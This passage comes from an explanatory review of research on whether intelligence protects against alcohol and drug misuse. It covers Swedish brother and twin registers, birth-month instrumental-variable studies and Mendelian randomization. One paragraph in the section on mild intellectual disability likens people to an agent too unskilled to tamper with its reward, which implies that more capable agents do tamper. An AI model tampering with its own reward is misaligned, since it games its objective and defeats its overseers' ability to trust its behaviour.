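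Cooke, Stephenson and colleagues (2024), in *Association between adolescent alcohol use and cognitive function in young adulthood*, studied 812 Finnish twins. They recorded how often the twins drank and got drunk at 14 and 17, then gave them cognitive tests at about 22. Only vocabulary showed a possible effect. Among identical twins, drinking one standard deviation more often than one's twin was associated with scoring about 0.3 standard deviations lower on vocabulary.

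The vocabulary result may be a chance finding. With 11 test results and two measures of drinking, there were 22 comparisons at each stage of the analysis. If alcohol had no effect, about one would still pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. The vocabulary result was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Most of the twins also drank little, averaging about two days a month at 17, so the study cannot rule out damage from heavy drinking.

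### Who gets counted

Medical records include only people who see a doctor, and Heyman and colleagues point out that most people who meet the criteria for drug dependence do not use treatment facilities. Intelligent people may be better at hiding a drug problem, or may have jobs that make it easier to hide, in which case records would make intelligence look more protective than it is. Records could also make it look less protective than it is, if intelligent people recognise a problem earlier and ask for help.

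The bias would have to be large to explain the Nordic results without any real effect. If disorders were equally common at every level of intelligence, a ratio of 1.9 for every 15 IQ points would mean that, among people with a disorder, those with an IQ of 85 were about 3.6 times (1.9 × 1.9) as likely to enter the records as those with an IQ of 115.

Among the Swedish conscripts, lower IQ also went with more alcohol-related deaths. If intelligent drinkers merely avoided hospital, we would expect little or no difference in deaths. The link was somewhat weaker than for hospital admissions, which could partly reflect bias in who gets admitted. Death records may be biased too, because doctors may be less willing to record alcohol as a cause of death for a patient with high social standing.

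Surveys reach people who never see a doctor, but they depend on honest answers. In the Boston study, which promised anonymity, 34 of the 77 clinic patients said they had used an illicit drug in the past 30 days, and urine tests found an illicit drug in 29 patients. The patients were therefore fairly candid, though urine tests miss many drugs after a few days. Dishonesty would bias the results only if it varied with intelligence. Surveys would exaggerate how much more often intelligent people try drugs if those people felt safer admitting to past use, and understate the difference if they were more cautious.

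Surveys also lose people over time, and those with low scores and heavy drug use may be especially likely to leave, which too would make high scorers look like the more frequent users. White and Batty had data on nearly 70 per cent of the people with childhood IQ scores. Suppose that 40 per cent of women in the bottom third of scores were missing, and that 11 per cent of those who remained had used cannabis, compared with 21 per cent of women in the top third. For the two groups to have the same true rate, 36 per cent of the missing women would have to be users, more than three times the rate among those who stayed. Dropout could explain some of the link, but probably not all of it.

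The protective pattern does not depend on medical records alone, because it also appeared among the American veterans, who reported their own drug use.

### Laws, prices and drinking habits

People in the same cohort grow up under much the same laws and customs, so laws and customs alone cannot create a link between intelligence and drug use. But they can affect whether the link is positive or negative. If a drug is expensive, for example, people with higher scores may use it more because they earn more. This could help explain why the link was stronger for cocaine than for cannabis among British women born in 1958.

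Drinking is the clearest case. Hatch and colleagues note that among people born in Britain in 1946, those in higher social classes generally drank more. Yet in a study of people born in Aberdeen in the 1950s, those with higher childhood ability reported fewer hangovers, partly because they had reached a higher class as adults. Both results could be true if professional people drink often but seldom get very drunk. That would fit the Norwegian and Wisconsin studies, in which people with higher scores drank more often but didn't get drunk more often. It fits less well with the 1970 British cohort, in which people with higher ability reported both more drinking and more problems with alcohol.

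Cannabis has also become stronger. According to Bourque and Potvin, it contained between 0.5 and 4 per cent THC, its main intoxicating ingredient, in the 1970s, while modern strains can contain 15 per cent or more. Yet surveys cited by Sorkhou, Bedder and George (2021) in *The Behavioral Sequelae of Cannabis Use in Healthy People* found that the share of American adults who considered recreational cannabis risky fell from 51.3 per cent in 2002 to 40.3 per cent in 2012. If intelligent people choose drugs partly by judging the risks, the link between intelligence and cannabis use could change as the drug's strength and reputation do. Among the English pupils who were 13 or 14 in 2004, however, the most able were still the most likely to use cannabis at 18 to 20.

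### What comparing brothers can remove

A within-family comparison tests whether the sibling with the higher intelligence score is more or less likely to use drugs. Siblings share parents and usually a home, so many differences between families cannot affect the result. Full siblings share about half of the genes that vary between people, and identical twins share almost all of them.

| Possible bias | What a within-family comparison does |
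|---|---|
| Family income and class | Removes most of it, although a family's income can change between one child and the next |
| Parents' drinking, drug use and mental health | Removes what the siblings share; differences in the genes they inherit remain, except between identical twins |
| Education | Leaves differences in how long each sibling studied, which could be a mediator |
| Conduct problems, impulsivity and attention disorders | Removes only the part that siblings share |
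| Drugs lowering test scores | Leaves it, unless both siblings took the test before using drugs |
| Intelligent people avoiding medical records | Leaves it if the more intelligent sibling is better at hiding a problem |
| Errors in test scores | Makes them matter more, because siblings' true scores differ less than strangers' do |
| Laws, prices and drinking habits | Removes most of the difference for siblings close in age, but cannot show whether the result would hold in another country or generation |

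## Comparisons of brothers and twins

When brothers grow up in the same Swedish family, the one with the lower intelligence score is more likely to end up in court, in hospital or dead because of alcohol or drugs. Family income and class therefore cannot explain the whole link between intelligence and addiction. Genes might still explain it, because some could affect both test scores and addiction. Comparing identical twins would be a better test, but few of them differ much in intelligence, and two large Swedish studies suggest opposite answers about those who do.

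### What relatives share

Behavioural geneticists attribute the differences between people to genes, to the upbringing that siblings share, and to individual experience. Individual experience means everything other than genes that makes siblings differ, such as an illness or a different set of friends. In practice it also includes measurement error, such as the effect of a bad day on a test score. Different kinds of relatives share genes and upbringing to different degrees.

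| Pair | Shared share of the genes that vary between people | Same upbringing? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins | Almost 100% | Yes |
| Fraternal twins | About 50% | Yes |
| Full brothers raised together | About 50% | Yes |
| Full brothers raised apart | About 50% | No |
| Half-brothers with the same mother | About 25% | Usually |

Suppose the correlation in test scores is 0.75 between identical twins and 0.45 between fraternal twins. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, the gap of 0.30 must come from the half of the genes that only identical twins share. All the genes together then account for twice that, or 60 per cent of the variation in scores. Shared upbringing accounts for the rest of the identical twins' resemblance, 15 per cent, and individual experience for the remaining 25 per cent.

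Researchers can use the same method to study two traits at once, by comparing one twin's test score with the other twin's drug misuse. If a high score in one twin predicts less misuse in the other, and the link is stronger in identical twins than in fraternal twins, some of the same genes probably influence both traits.

A genetic correlation measures how closely the genetic influences on two traits are related, on a scale from −1 to 1. A value of −0.5 for intelligence and misuse would mean that genes linked to higher scores tend to be linked to less misuse. A unique-environment correlation is the same measure for individual experience. It is negative if the higher-scoring of two identical twins tends to have fewer problems with drugs.

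A negative genetic correlation is compatible with two explanations. Intelligence may protect people, in which case any gene that raises intelligence also lowers the risk of misuse. Or some genes may make people impulsive, which lowers their test scores and separately leads them to misuse drugs. The unique-environment correlation can help to tell these apart. If intelligence protects people, it should do so whether it comes from genes or from a good teacher, so this correlation should also be negative.

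### 1.36 million Swedish men

The largest of these studies, *Cognitive ability and risk for substance misuse in men* (Latvala, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues, 2016), followed 1,361,066 Swedish men from their conscription tests at about age 18, for an average of 17 years and a maximum of 35 years. It recorded each man's first "misuse event", which could be a conviction, medical treatment or death involving alcohol or drugs. Convictions included drink-driving, and the medical events included overdoses and alcoholic liver disease.

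Men in the lowest of the nine intelligence stanines had 131 events per 10,000 person-years (one person-year is one man followed for one year). The rate fell at every step up the scale, to 15 in the highest stanine.

Latvala and colleagues then compared 570,963 men from 271,113 families, each only with his own brothers. A family in which nobody had an event therefore added no information. The table gives the hazard ratio for a score one stanine lower. Because hazard ratios multiply, the last column compares their logarithms.

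| Outcome | All men | Between brothers | Share of the link that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any misuse event | 1.29 | 1.21 | 75% |
| Alcohol, medical records and deaths | 1.32 | 1.23 | 75% |
| Drugs, medical records and deaths | 1.46 | 1.36 | 81% |

One standard deviation was 1.9 stanines in this sample. The ratio per standard deviation for any event is therefore 1.29^1.9, or about 1.62, among all men and 1.21^1.9, or about 1.44, between brothers. For drugs, the ratios are about 2.05 among all men and 1.79 between brothers.

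Adjusting for the father's occupation and the parents' country of birth lowered the overall ratio only from 1.29 to 1.28, much less than comparing brothers did. Families must therefore differ in ways that occupation hardly captures, such as the parents' own drinking or the genes they pass on.

Reverse causation is unlikely to explain much of the result. The main analysis left out men who already had a misuse event on record when they took the test, and adding them back made no difference. Some of the remaining men may have been drinking heavily without appearing in any register.

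### How genes could explain the difference between brothers

A link that persists between brothers can look like proof that intelligence protects people, but genes could produce it too. To investigate this, Latvala and colleagues estimated genetic and unique-environment correlations in three ways:

- They compared 133,504 pairs of full brothers with 3,163 pairs of half-brothers who had the same mother. They assumed that the half-brothers had grown up together, because Swedish children had nearly always stayed with their mother when parents separated.
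- They compared full brothers raised together with 449 pairs whom adoption had separated.
- They compared 1,819 pairs of identical twins with 1,700 pairs of fraternal twins.

The genetic correlation was between −0.39 and −0.52 in all three comparisons, so genes associated with higher intelligence scores also tend to be associated with less misuse. Shared upbringing explained 12 to 20 per cent of the variation in intelligence but had no detectable effect on misuse. The unique-environment correlation was positive in both comparisons of brothers and close to zero in the twins, whereas a protective effect of intelligence should have made it negative.

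An invented example shows how these results fit with the difference between brothers. Suppose that genes account for 60 per cent of the variation in both intelligence and the risk of misuse. Individual experience accounts for 25 per cent of the variation in intelligence and 40 per cent of the variation in risk. Shared upbringing accounts for the remaining 15 per cent in intelligence and has no effect on risk. In this example, the genetic influences on intelligence and risk have a correlation of −0.45, and the influences of individual experience have a correlation of +0.1.

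The link through genes is then √(0.60 × 0.60) × −0.45 = −0.27, and the link through experience is √(0.25 × 0.40) × 0.1 = +0.032. Full brothers differ in only half of the genetic variation, which halves the link through genes. Identical twins do not differ in it. Dividing the total link by the variation in scores gives the change in risk, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation increase in IQ.

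| Comparison | Link through genes | Link through experience | Variation in scores | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | −0.27 | +0.032 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| Full brothers | −0.135 | +0.032 | 0.55 | −0.19 |
| Identical twins | 0 | +0.032 | 0.25 | +0.13 |

In this example, about four-fifths of the link remains between brothers, close to the three-quarters in the real data, even though intelligence protects nobody and the higher-scoring identical twin has a slightly higher risk. So the Swedish comparison of brothers rules out family income as the main explanation but cannot show that intelligence itself protects people. Latvala and colleagues attribute the link mainly to genes but say they cannot rule out a causal effect.

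### Two Swedish answers about identical twins

A second Swedish study, *School achievement, IQ, and risk of alcohol use disorder* (Kendler, Ohlsson and colleagues, 2017), concluded instead that low cognitive ability is partly a cause of alcohol disorders. It used the IQ scores of 554,644 men tested between the ages of 18 and 20. Each additional standard deviation of IQ was associated with a hazard ratio of 0.54 for alcohol disorders. The link was weaker in comparisons of relatives, but it did not disappear. For identical twins who differed in IQ, Kendler and colleagues predicted a hazard ratio of 0.72, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.65 to 0.79.

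The 0.72 is a prediction from a model fitted to cousins, full siblings and identical twins together. There are far fewer identical twins than cousins or siblings, so the result depends heavily on the model. Kendler's group usually assumes in such models that the logarithm of the hazard ratio changes linearly with the proportion of genes that relatives share. Full brothers share half their genes, which would put them midway between 0.54 and 0.72 on the logarithmic scale, at √(0.54 × 0.72) = 0.62. About 77 per cent of the link would then remain when brothers are compared, almost the same as the 75 per cent that Latvala and colleagues found for alcohol.

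The two studies therefore seem to agree about brothers but disagree about how to extrapolate from brothers to identical twins. In the invented example, the change in risk goes from −0.24 among all men to −0.19 between brothers. Extending that line by the same distance gives about −0.14 for identical twins, so nearly 60 per cent of the link would remain, but the true figure in the example is +0.13. The straight line misses the sudden change at the end because genes still account for most of the difference between brothers' scores but none of the difference between identical twins' scores. Kendler and colleagues could therefore have reached a similar prediction even if intelligence protected nobody.

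But the positive correlation that Latvala and colleagues found also depends on the assumption that shared upbringing doesn't affect misuse. They found no significant effect of upbringing, so they removed it from the model before testing the unique-environment correlation. If upbringing has even a small effect, removing it can give that correlation the wrong sign.

Suppose instead that shared upbringing in the example accounts for 3 per cent of the variation in misuse, and that homes that raise test scores usually lower misuse. The links through genes, upbringing and experience could then be −0.16, −0.055 and −0.023. These figures give the same results as before for all men and for brothers. But for identical twins the change in risk becomes −0.023/0.25, or about −0.09, so the higher-scoring twin is now better protected.

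Only data on half-brothers, brothers raised apart and identical twins can distinguish these two versions of the example, and there are few such pairs. Latvala and colleagues note that twin studies often cannot detect a small effect of shared upbringing. But they argue that upbringing probably does not explain much of the link, because their three comparisons rest on different assumptions and gave similar results. That is a good argument against a large effect of upbringing, but in the example a very small effect was enough to reverse the sign.

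Intelligence could also protect people while something else about their individual experience raises their risk. Latvala and colleagues mention such "counterbalancing" influences without identifying them. Both studies are therefore compatible with a modest protective effect or with none. *Measures of General Intelligence and Risk for Alcohol Use Disorder*, a later Swedish study, also compared brothers and again found that the one with the lower IQ was at greater risk, according to PsyPost's *Lower IQ in youth predicts higher alcoholism risk in adulthood*. This does not resolve the question, because genes could explain that difference as well.

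### Drinking and smoking among Minnesota twins

The higher-scoring twin may well be the one who drinks and smokes more. Wendy Johnson and colleagues studied alcohol and nicotine use at age 24 among men and women in the Minnesota Twin Family Study. Their abstract, reproduced in Alcohol Reports' *How intelligence and education contribute to substance use* (2010), says that higher IQ went with greater use of both when genes and family background were controlled for. It also describes the effects of IQ and education on smoking and drinking as "moderately negative", which evidently means bad for health, not that intelligent people used less.

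Latvala and colleagues also read the Minnesota study this way, citing it as an earlier example of the positive correlation they found. Rogne and colleagues cite a US twin study in which cognitive ability predicted alcohol consumption independently of family background and genes.

This result fits the British cohorts, in which more intelligent children were more likely to try drugs. It also suggests that family background does not cause that pattern, at least for alcohol. Genes and upbringing may even hide part of it. If genes linked to higher scores are also linked to less drinking, the extra drinking among higher scorers will look smaller in a comparison of unrelated people than in a comparison of twins.

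Differences in drinking and smoking at 17 accounted for the effects at 24, so the higher-scoring twins must already have been drinking and smoking more at 17, before most of them could have gone to university. This counts against the idea that intelligent people drink more mainly because student life encourages it. Curiosity or friends who drink could have had an effect by that age.

The finding about education is less certain. *Smoking remains associated with education after controlling for social background* (2022) combined 18 groups of twins, with 10,527 pairs who differed in both education and smoking. The twin who smoked had less education than the twin who had never smoked, which is the opposite of the Minnesota result. The gap was smaller between identical twins than between fraternal twins, which suggests that genes explain part of it. Many people have not finished their education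 at 24, so the larger study is probably the better guide to smoking and schooling. But it does not measure intelligence, so it cannot overturn the Minnesota result for IQ.

### Verbal ability among Finnish twins

Latvala, Tuulio-Henriksson and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic origins of the association between verbal ability and alcohol dependence symptoms*, gave 602 Finnish twins a vocabulary test at an average age of 26 and interviewed them about their drinking. Twins with lower scores had more symptoms of alcohol dependence, more problems caused by drinking and a larger maximum number of drinks in 24 hours. Genes accounted for 54 to 72 per cent of the variation in vocabulary and in the alcohol measures. The genetic correlations between vocabulary and these measures ranged from −0.20 to −0.31, weaker than those in the Swedish registers.

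Unlike the Minnesota researchers, the Finnish team focused on alcohol problems and heavy drinking, which may be why the overall link ran in the opposite direction. The team chose most of the twins because of their answers about alcohol problems at 18, including pairs who differed sharply, so the sample does not represent Finnish twins in general. The twins also took the vocabulary test after years of drinking, which could have lowered their scores, though Cooke and colleagues found only weak evidence of this.

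*Cognitive Functioning in Alcohol and Other Substance Use Disorders in Young Adulthood* (Latvala, 2011) found in a sample of 4,858 Finnish twins that genes mattered more for alcohol problems, relative to the environment, among people with more education than among people with less. Latvala suggests that social control may differ with education. A single genetic correlation for a whole country may therefore be an average over groups in which addiction has quite different causes.

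### Mild intellectual disability

People with a mild intellectual disability have low scores on intelligence tests and difficulty with some everyday skills. *Substance use-related problems in mild intellectual disability* (Påhlsson-Notini, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 18,307 such people in Sweden with 915,350 others of the same age and sex from the same regions. By the end of the study, 8.1 per cent of those with a disability had a diagnosis, a conviction or another recorded problem involving alcohol or drugs, compared with 4.1 per cent of the others. After adjustment for the parents' education, the hazard ratio was 1.81.

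People with a disability had a hazard ratio of 1.37 compared with their full siblings. On the logarithmic scale, this is a little over half of the association found before comparing siblings, so family factors explain more of the association here than among the Swedish conscripts. For drug use disorders alone, the ratio between siblings was 1.59. Comparing siblings lowered the ratio much more for men, from about 1.8 to 1.3, than for women, from about 1.9 to 1.7.

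The siblings differed in rates of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as well as in intelligence. ADHD affected 27 per cent of the people with an intellectual disability, 7 per cent of their siblings and under 4 per cent of the general population. ADHD makes people more impulsive, so it could explain some of the difference that remained within families.

Even 1.81 is lower than the conscription results would suggest. People with a mild disability score about two and a half standard deviations below average. If each standard deviation multiplied the hazard by 1.62, their risk would be more than three times that of an average person. One possible reason, discussed by Påhlsson-Notini and colleagues, is that people need some independence and money to get alcohol and drugs. People with a more severe disability have less of both and fewer problems with substances. One study they cite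 found that 2 per cent of Swedes over 55 with intellectual disabilities of any severity had a substance use disorder, against 4 per cent of the general population, although early deaths may have affected that comparison.

This is the closest human equivalent of an agent that lacks the skill to tamper with its reward. Such people may avoid addiction because they cannot easily get the drug, even if they would be vulnerable to it. So at the low end of the scale, a little more ability could increase the risk, as it does for the reward-maximising agent in the diamond example.

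### Errors in test scores and influence between siblings

Small errors in test scores have a large effect on comparisons of identical twins. *Examination of the genetic factors underlying the cognitive variability associated with neurofibromatosis* cites a correlation of 0.85 between the IQs of identical twins, so only 15 per cent of the variation in scores lies within pairs. If a tenth of all variation in scores is random error, error makes up two-thirds (0.10/0.15) of the variation within pairs. A comparison of the twins' scores would then show only about a third of any true effect of intelligence.

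The problem is smaller for brothers. If their scores have a correlation of 0.45, measurement error makes up about 18 per cent of the variation between them, compared with 10 per cent among all men. The link between brothers would then be 0.82/0.90, or 91 per cent, of the link among all men, even if families did not differ in any relevant way. So error, rather than family background, could explain about 9 of the 25 percentage points that disappeared in the Swedish comparison.

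*Familial confounding or measurement error?* (2024) tested the effect of measurement error using simulated identical twins whose scores were highly correlated. Even when error made up only a tenth of the variation, the estimates were clearly biased, and the risk of wrongly attributing associations to family background was high. Intelligence could therefore protect people more than twin comparisons suggest. But random error can only pull a unique-environment correlation towards zero, so it cannot explain the positive correlation among the Swedish brothers.

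The Swedish study also has very few informative twins. With a correlation of 0.85 between identical twins' IQs, about 7 per cent of pairs differ by 15 points or more. That is roughly 120 of the study's 1,819 identical pairs, or 240 men. If 9 per cent of these men had a misuse event, as in the full sample, any estimate based on large IQ differences between identical twins would depend on about 20 men with an event.

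Siblings can also influence each other. If a man persuades his less cautious brother to stay away from heroin, his intelligence has protected them both, so the effect won't show up in a comparison of the two. Nor will his influence show up if he introduces his brother to cannabis. Rivalry could instead make intelligence look more protective than it is, for example if one brother takes drugs partly because the other does better at school.

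Most of this evidence comes from men, because the armed forces tested them. Kendler and colleagues included women in a separate analysis of school achievement at 16, which covered almost 1.8 million people. Each standard deviation of higher achievement multiplied the hazard of an alcohol disorder by 0.47 in men and 0.52 in women. The predicted hazard ratios for identical twins were 0.66 for men and 0.67 for women. The association therefore looks similar in both sexes, but school achievement also depends on effort, and the twin predictions are as uncertain as the one for IQ.

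None of these family studies followed only people who already used a drug, so they cannot fully separate the risk of trying it from the risk of losing control of it. Kendler and colleagues came closest in another analysis, which adjusted for how much the young men drank and whether they already had alcohol problems when they took the IQ test. The link between lower IQ and later alcohol disorders was no weaker after this adjustment, which suggests that much of the difference in risk arises after people start drinking.

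## Natural experiments with birth month and genes

Comparing brothers removes the influence of family income but leaves differences in their genes, schooling and temperament. Researchers can also look for a chance event that changes one thing about people, such as their school marks, and see whether their drug use changes too. They have used two such events, the month people were born and the genes they inherited.

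Birth month and genes can each serve as an instrumental variable, which shifts the supposed cause and affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose a lottery gives half the children in a town free tutoring, which raises their marks by an average of half a standard deviation. Years later, 3 per cent of the winners and 4 per cent of the losers have a drug disorder. Half a standard deviation in marks therefore lowered the risk by one percentage point, so a full standard deviation would lower it by 1/0.5 = 2 percentage points. Impulsive children may get worse marks and also take more drugs, but they are as likely to win as anyone else, so they do not distort the comparison.

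The calculation would be wrong if tutoring also kept children at home on evenings when their friends were trying drugs, because part of the fall in risk would then have nothing to do with marks. Researchers can use data to check whether an instrument shifts the supposed cause, but they mostly have to argue that it affects the outcome in no other way.

### Birth month and school marks

Miranda and Andersson explain in *Is Month of Birth Associated with School Outcomes in Sweden?* that children typically start school in the calendar year they reach a given age. Those born in January are therefore the oldest in their class and those born in December the youngest.

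In *Academic Achievement and Drug Abuse Risk Assessed Using Instrumental Variable Analysis* (2018), Kendler, Ohlsson and colleagues used birth month to study 934,462 people born in Sweden between 1971 and 1982. They compared people's marks at 16 with later signs of drug abuse in medical, criminal and pharmacy records. Each later month of birth lowered marks by 0.0225 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a standard deviation between January and December. A companion study, *Nature of the causal relationship between academic achievement and the risk* (2020), did the same for alcohol use disorder.

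The table gives the hazard ratio for marks one standard deviation lower.

| | Drug abuse | Alcohol disorder |
|---|---|---|
| People | 934,462 | 930,182 |
| Simple association | 2.33 (2.30–2.35) | 2.14 (2.11–2.17) |
| Using birth month | 2.04 (1.75–2.33) | 1.52 (1.28–1.80) |
| Using birth month, adjusted for parents' education | 1.92 (1.67–2.22) | 1.43 (1.20–1.69) |
| Predicted for identical twins with different marks | 1.79 (1.64–1.92) | 1.44 (1.35–1.52) |

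On the logarithmic scale, the adjusted birth-month estimate is 77 per cent of the simple association for drug abuse and 47 per cent for alcohol disorders. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that poor marks cause most of the extra drug abuse among people with poor marks, but only about half of their extra alcohol disorders.

The twin figures come from models fitted to several kinds of relatives. The drug study had 263,222 pairs of cousins, 154,295 pairs of full siblings and only 1,623 pairs of identical twins who differed in marks. Its twin estimate therefore depends heavily on the model, as does the prediction by Kendler's group for IQ and alcohol. Still, this method and the birth-month method can go wrong in different ways, so their rough agreement gives some support to both. However, the alcohol and drug studies cover almost the same people, so the alcohol study is not an independent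 check on the drug study.

### Other effects of being the youngest in the class

Birth month changes marks so little that even a small effect through another route would greatly distort the estimates. The hazard ratio of 2.04 per standard deviation for drug abuse means that people born in December have a hazard only about 19 per cent higher than people born in January. If being the youngest raised the risk of drug abuse by 5 per cent for reasons unrelated to marks, the estimate should have been about 1.68. An effect of the same size on alcohol abuse would reduce that estimate from 1.52 to about 1.25.

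Birth month could affect substance use in several ways other than through school marks. Kuntsi, Larsson and colleagues (2021), in *The Combined Effects of Young Relative Age and Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, compared Swedes born in November or December with those born in January or February. Among people without ADHD, those born late in the year had 1.14 times the odds of a substance use disorder between the ages of 15 and 23. They also had 1.14 times the odds of depression. Depression could lead someone to drink regardless of their marks, but if poor marks caused the depression, it would be part of the effect of marks.

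Some differences appear well before pupils get their marks at 16. *Relative age as a risk factor for psychiatric diagnoses in children* found that, between the ages of 4 and 10, girls born at full term in October to December had 1.78 times the odds of an ADHD diagnosis compared with girls born in January to March, and the figure for boys was 1.45. Teachers and doctors may be mistaking immaturity for a disorder, but a diagnosis can still change how adults treat a child. *Association of Relative Age in the School Year* cites other studies in which the youngest pupils had lower self-esteem and more trouble with other children.

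In the drug study, Kendler and colleagues found no association between birth month and drug abuse among people with the same marks (hazard ratio 1.000). This result could still hide a harmful effect of being the youngest. A December child who matches a January child's marks has made up for being younger, and may well have more self-control or more helpful parents, which would also reduce the risk of drug abuse.

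*The causal impact of older siblings’ academic achievement on younger siblings’ risk* (Kendler, Ohlsson and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study by the same group, gives a better reason for doubt. It used birth month to test whether one child's marks affect a sibling's drug use. In 309,666 pairs, marks one standard deviation lower in the older sibling appeared to raise the younger one's lifetime risk of a drug use disorder by 1.88 percentage points. But in the reverse analysis, lower marks in the younger sibling appeared to raise the older one's risk by 2.44 points. Even if younger siblings influence older ones, it is hard to believe that the effect is stronger in that direction. Kendler and colleagues acknowledge that family-level factors may be contributing. If birth month is correlated with family characteristics, the estimates of how people's own marks affect their risk could also be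 too high.

In a study of 1,392,800 Swedish men, Kendler and others used birth month as an instrument for resilience at 18. If birth month affects drug abuse only through resilience, it cannot also do so only through school marks, unless one of these leads to the other. American economists similarly disputed whether season of birth could be used to estimate the effect of schooling on earnings. *On the Validity of Season of Birth as an Instrument* (Bound and Jaeger, 1996) found evidence that season of birth was linked to earnings even among people whom compulsory schooling laws did not affect.

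### Marks without intelligence

Even if birth month were a perfect instrument for marks, it would not be one for intelligence. *Too Young to Leave the Nest* (Black, Devereux and Salvanes, 2008) uses the IQ tests that Norwegian men take at about 18 when they enrol for military service. Because the men took the test at slightly different ages, the researchers could separate the effect of starting school young from the effect of being young at the test. Men who had started school younger scored slightly higher, if anything, but being older at the test helped much more.

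So the youngest pupils probably get lower marks at 16 mainly because they are up to 11 months less mature than their classmates, not because they will be less intelligent adults. If the same is true in Sweden, the birth-month studies compare people with different marks but nearly the same adult intelligence. Any effect on addiction must then come from something other than intelligence, such as discouragement, the friends pupils make or the courses they can get into. In the journal version of the Norwegian study, Black, Devereux and Salvanes (2011) also report that boys who started school older were less likely to have poor mental health at 18.

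The birth-month results therefore weaken the case that reasoning ability protects people from addiction. Intelligent children usually get good marks. If good marks themselves reduce the risk of addiction, some of the protection that researchers attribute to intelligence comes from success at school, which could protect a person who is no better at foreseeing what a drug will do.

### Genes as a lottery

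Natural experiments that change only intelligence are hard to find. School reforms can change how long people stay in education, but there are no comparable reforms of intelligence, as Davies, Hill and colleagues (2019) point out in *Multivariable two-sample Mendelian randomization estimates of the effects of intelligence and education*. They used genes instead, a method called Mendelian randomization.

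At each place in the DNA where people differ, a child inherits at random one of the mother's two copies and one of the father's two. Drinking later in life cannot change the inherited variants, so even if heavy drinking lowers test scores, it cannot create a false link between a variant and drinking.

The method works best when biologists know what a gene does. *Low to Moderate Prenatal Alcohol Exposure and Neurodevelopmental Outcomes* describes a rare variant of the ADH1B gene that makes the body turn alcohol into a toxic substance faster. Drinking makes people with this variant feel sick and their hearts race, so they drink less. Researchers can compare people with and without the variant to study what alcohol does to health.

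No single gene affects intelligence as clearly, so researchers use many variants, each with a tiny effect on test scores. Suppose one variant raises scores by 0.02 standard deviations and lowers the log odds of addiction by 0.004. Dividing the change in log odds by the change in scores gives an effect of −0.2 per standard deviation of intelligence, or an odds ratio of about 0.82. The researchers repeat this for every variant and average the results.

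The method's weak point is that a genetic variant can affect addiction without acting through intelligence. If a variant makes people impulsive, and this separately affects their test scores and their drinking, the calculation will wrongly treat the effect on drinking as an effect of intelligence. A variant that raises intelligence, which leads to more education and then to less addiction, causes no problem, because education is part of how intelligence has its effect.

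Researchers can look for such variants by checking whether the estimates from all the variants agree. If variants act only through intelligence, one that raises scores twice as much should lower the risk twice as much. A variant that departs far from this pattern probably also affects the risk in some other way. Some methods identify these outliers and correct for them, but they do not help if most of the variants affect both intelligence and impulsiveness.

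Parents' genes can also bias these studies. A child inherits a parent's variants at random, but the studies mostly compare people from different families, whose parents had different variants to pass on. Davies and colleagues cite a study of education-linked variants that parents carried but did not pass on. These variants were still associated with the children's health, about 40 per cent as strongly as the variants the children inherited. The association must have arisen because the parents' genes affected the home, or because people with similar genes tend to have children together.

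Despite these problems, the method can reproduce the opposite results for drinking and smoking found in the British cohorts. Using data on 138,670 people in UK Biobank, Davies and colleagues estimated that one standard deviation of intelligence raised drinking by 0.29 points on a five-point scale and made people 4.9 percentage points less likely ever to have smoked. When they separated intelligence from education, the effect of intelligence on drinking fell to 0.19 points but was still clear.

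### IQ and alcohol disorders in half a million men

*Measures of General Intelligence and Risk for Alcohol Use Disorder*, published in 2025 by Andrea Johansson Capusan and colleagues, combined this genetic method with Swedish medical records. The records covered 573,855 men born between 1950 and 1962, none of whom had a substance use diagnosis when they took their conscription tests. The researchers followed most of them to about age 60.

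| IQ group | Men | Developed an alcohol disorder | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (stanines 1–3) | 119,217 | 10.0% | 1.43 |
| Medium (4–6) | 303,778 | 6.4% | 1 (comparison) |
| High (7–9) | 150,860 | 4.0% | 0.60 |

The hazard was 64 per cent higher in the low group than in the medium group, and 43 per cent higher after adjustment for depression and anxiety, ADHD, parents' substance use disorders and crowding in the childhood home. Some men might already have had an undiagnosed drinking problem at 18, but leaving out the first five years after the test lowered the adjusted figure only to 40 per cent.

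Capusan and colleagues write that low IQ adds more risk than high IQ removes. That is true of the percentages who developed a disorder: 10.0% of the low group did, 3.6 points more than the medium group's 6.4%, while the high group's 4.0% was only 2.4 points less. The adjusted hazard ratios suggest the opposite, because the medium group had 1.67 times (1/0.60) the hazard of the high group.

Comparing brothers is more informative. Men with low IQs had 1.37 times the hazard of their medium-IQ brothers, so most of the extra risk remained. Men with high IQs were not clearly better protected than their medium-IQ brothers. If foresight keeps people from addiction, more of it should have helped here too. Low ability seems to be a disadvantage, but unusually high ability may add little protection. Genes might explain even the result for low IQ, as Latvala's analysis of Swedish brothers suggested.

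Education explained about 14 per cent of the association between IQ and alcohol disorders, and mental health and ADHD explained almost none of it. When Sjölund adjusted for education, occupation and income together, nearly all of the association disappeared, but drinking may have affected the men's jobs and incomes. Most men finish their education before drinking can harm it as much, so 14 per cent is the better guide to the role of schooling alone.

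### Genetic results that differ between countries

For the genetic part of the study, the researchers tested whether variants associated with cognitive performance were also associated with alcohol disorders in two datasets. The larger covered 753,248 people, mainly in the United States and Britain but also in Australia, and included 113,325 cases. The other covered 500,348 people in Finland and included 20,597 cases.

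In both sets of data, genetic variants linked to lower cognitive performance were associated with more alcohol disorders. In the larger set, the effect was 0.11 per standard deviation. If this is a difference in log odds, the usual unit, the odds of a disorder were about 12 per cent higher for each standard deviation lower in cognitive performance. The difference in the Swedish records was much larger. The low-IQ group there had a 43 per cent higher hazard than the medium group, even though their average IQs were probably only a little more than one standard deviation apart.

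These variants had no significant effect on how much people drank. This is some of the best evidence that ability matters after people start drinking. If lower ability leads to alcohol disorders without making people drink more overall, it must affect how they drink or how easily they lose control.

The researchers then added other traits to the model to see how much of the effect of lower cognitive performance remained. These results are harder to interpret than the previous ones.

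| Also in the model | US, UK and Australia | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Education | No clear effect (−0.02) | Strong effect (0.56) |
| Depression | No clear effect (−0.03) | Effect remains (0.28) |
| Non-cognitive part of education | No clear effect (0.01) | No clear effect |

The non-cognitive part of education means the genetic influences on schooling that do not also affect test performance, such as those on perseverance.

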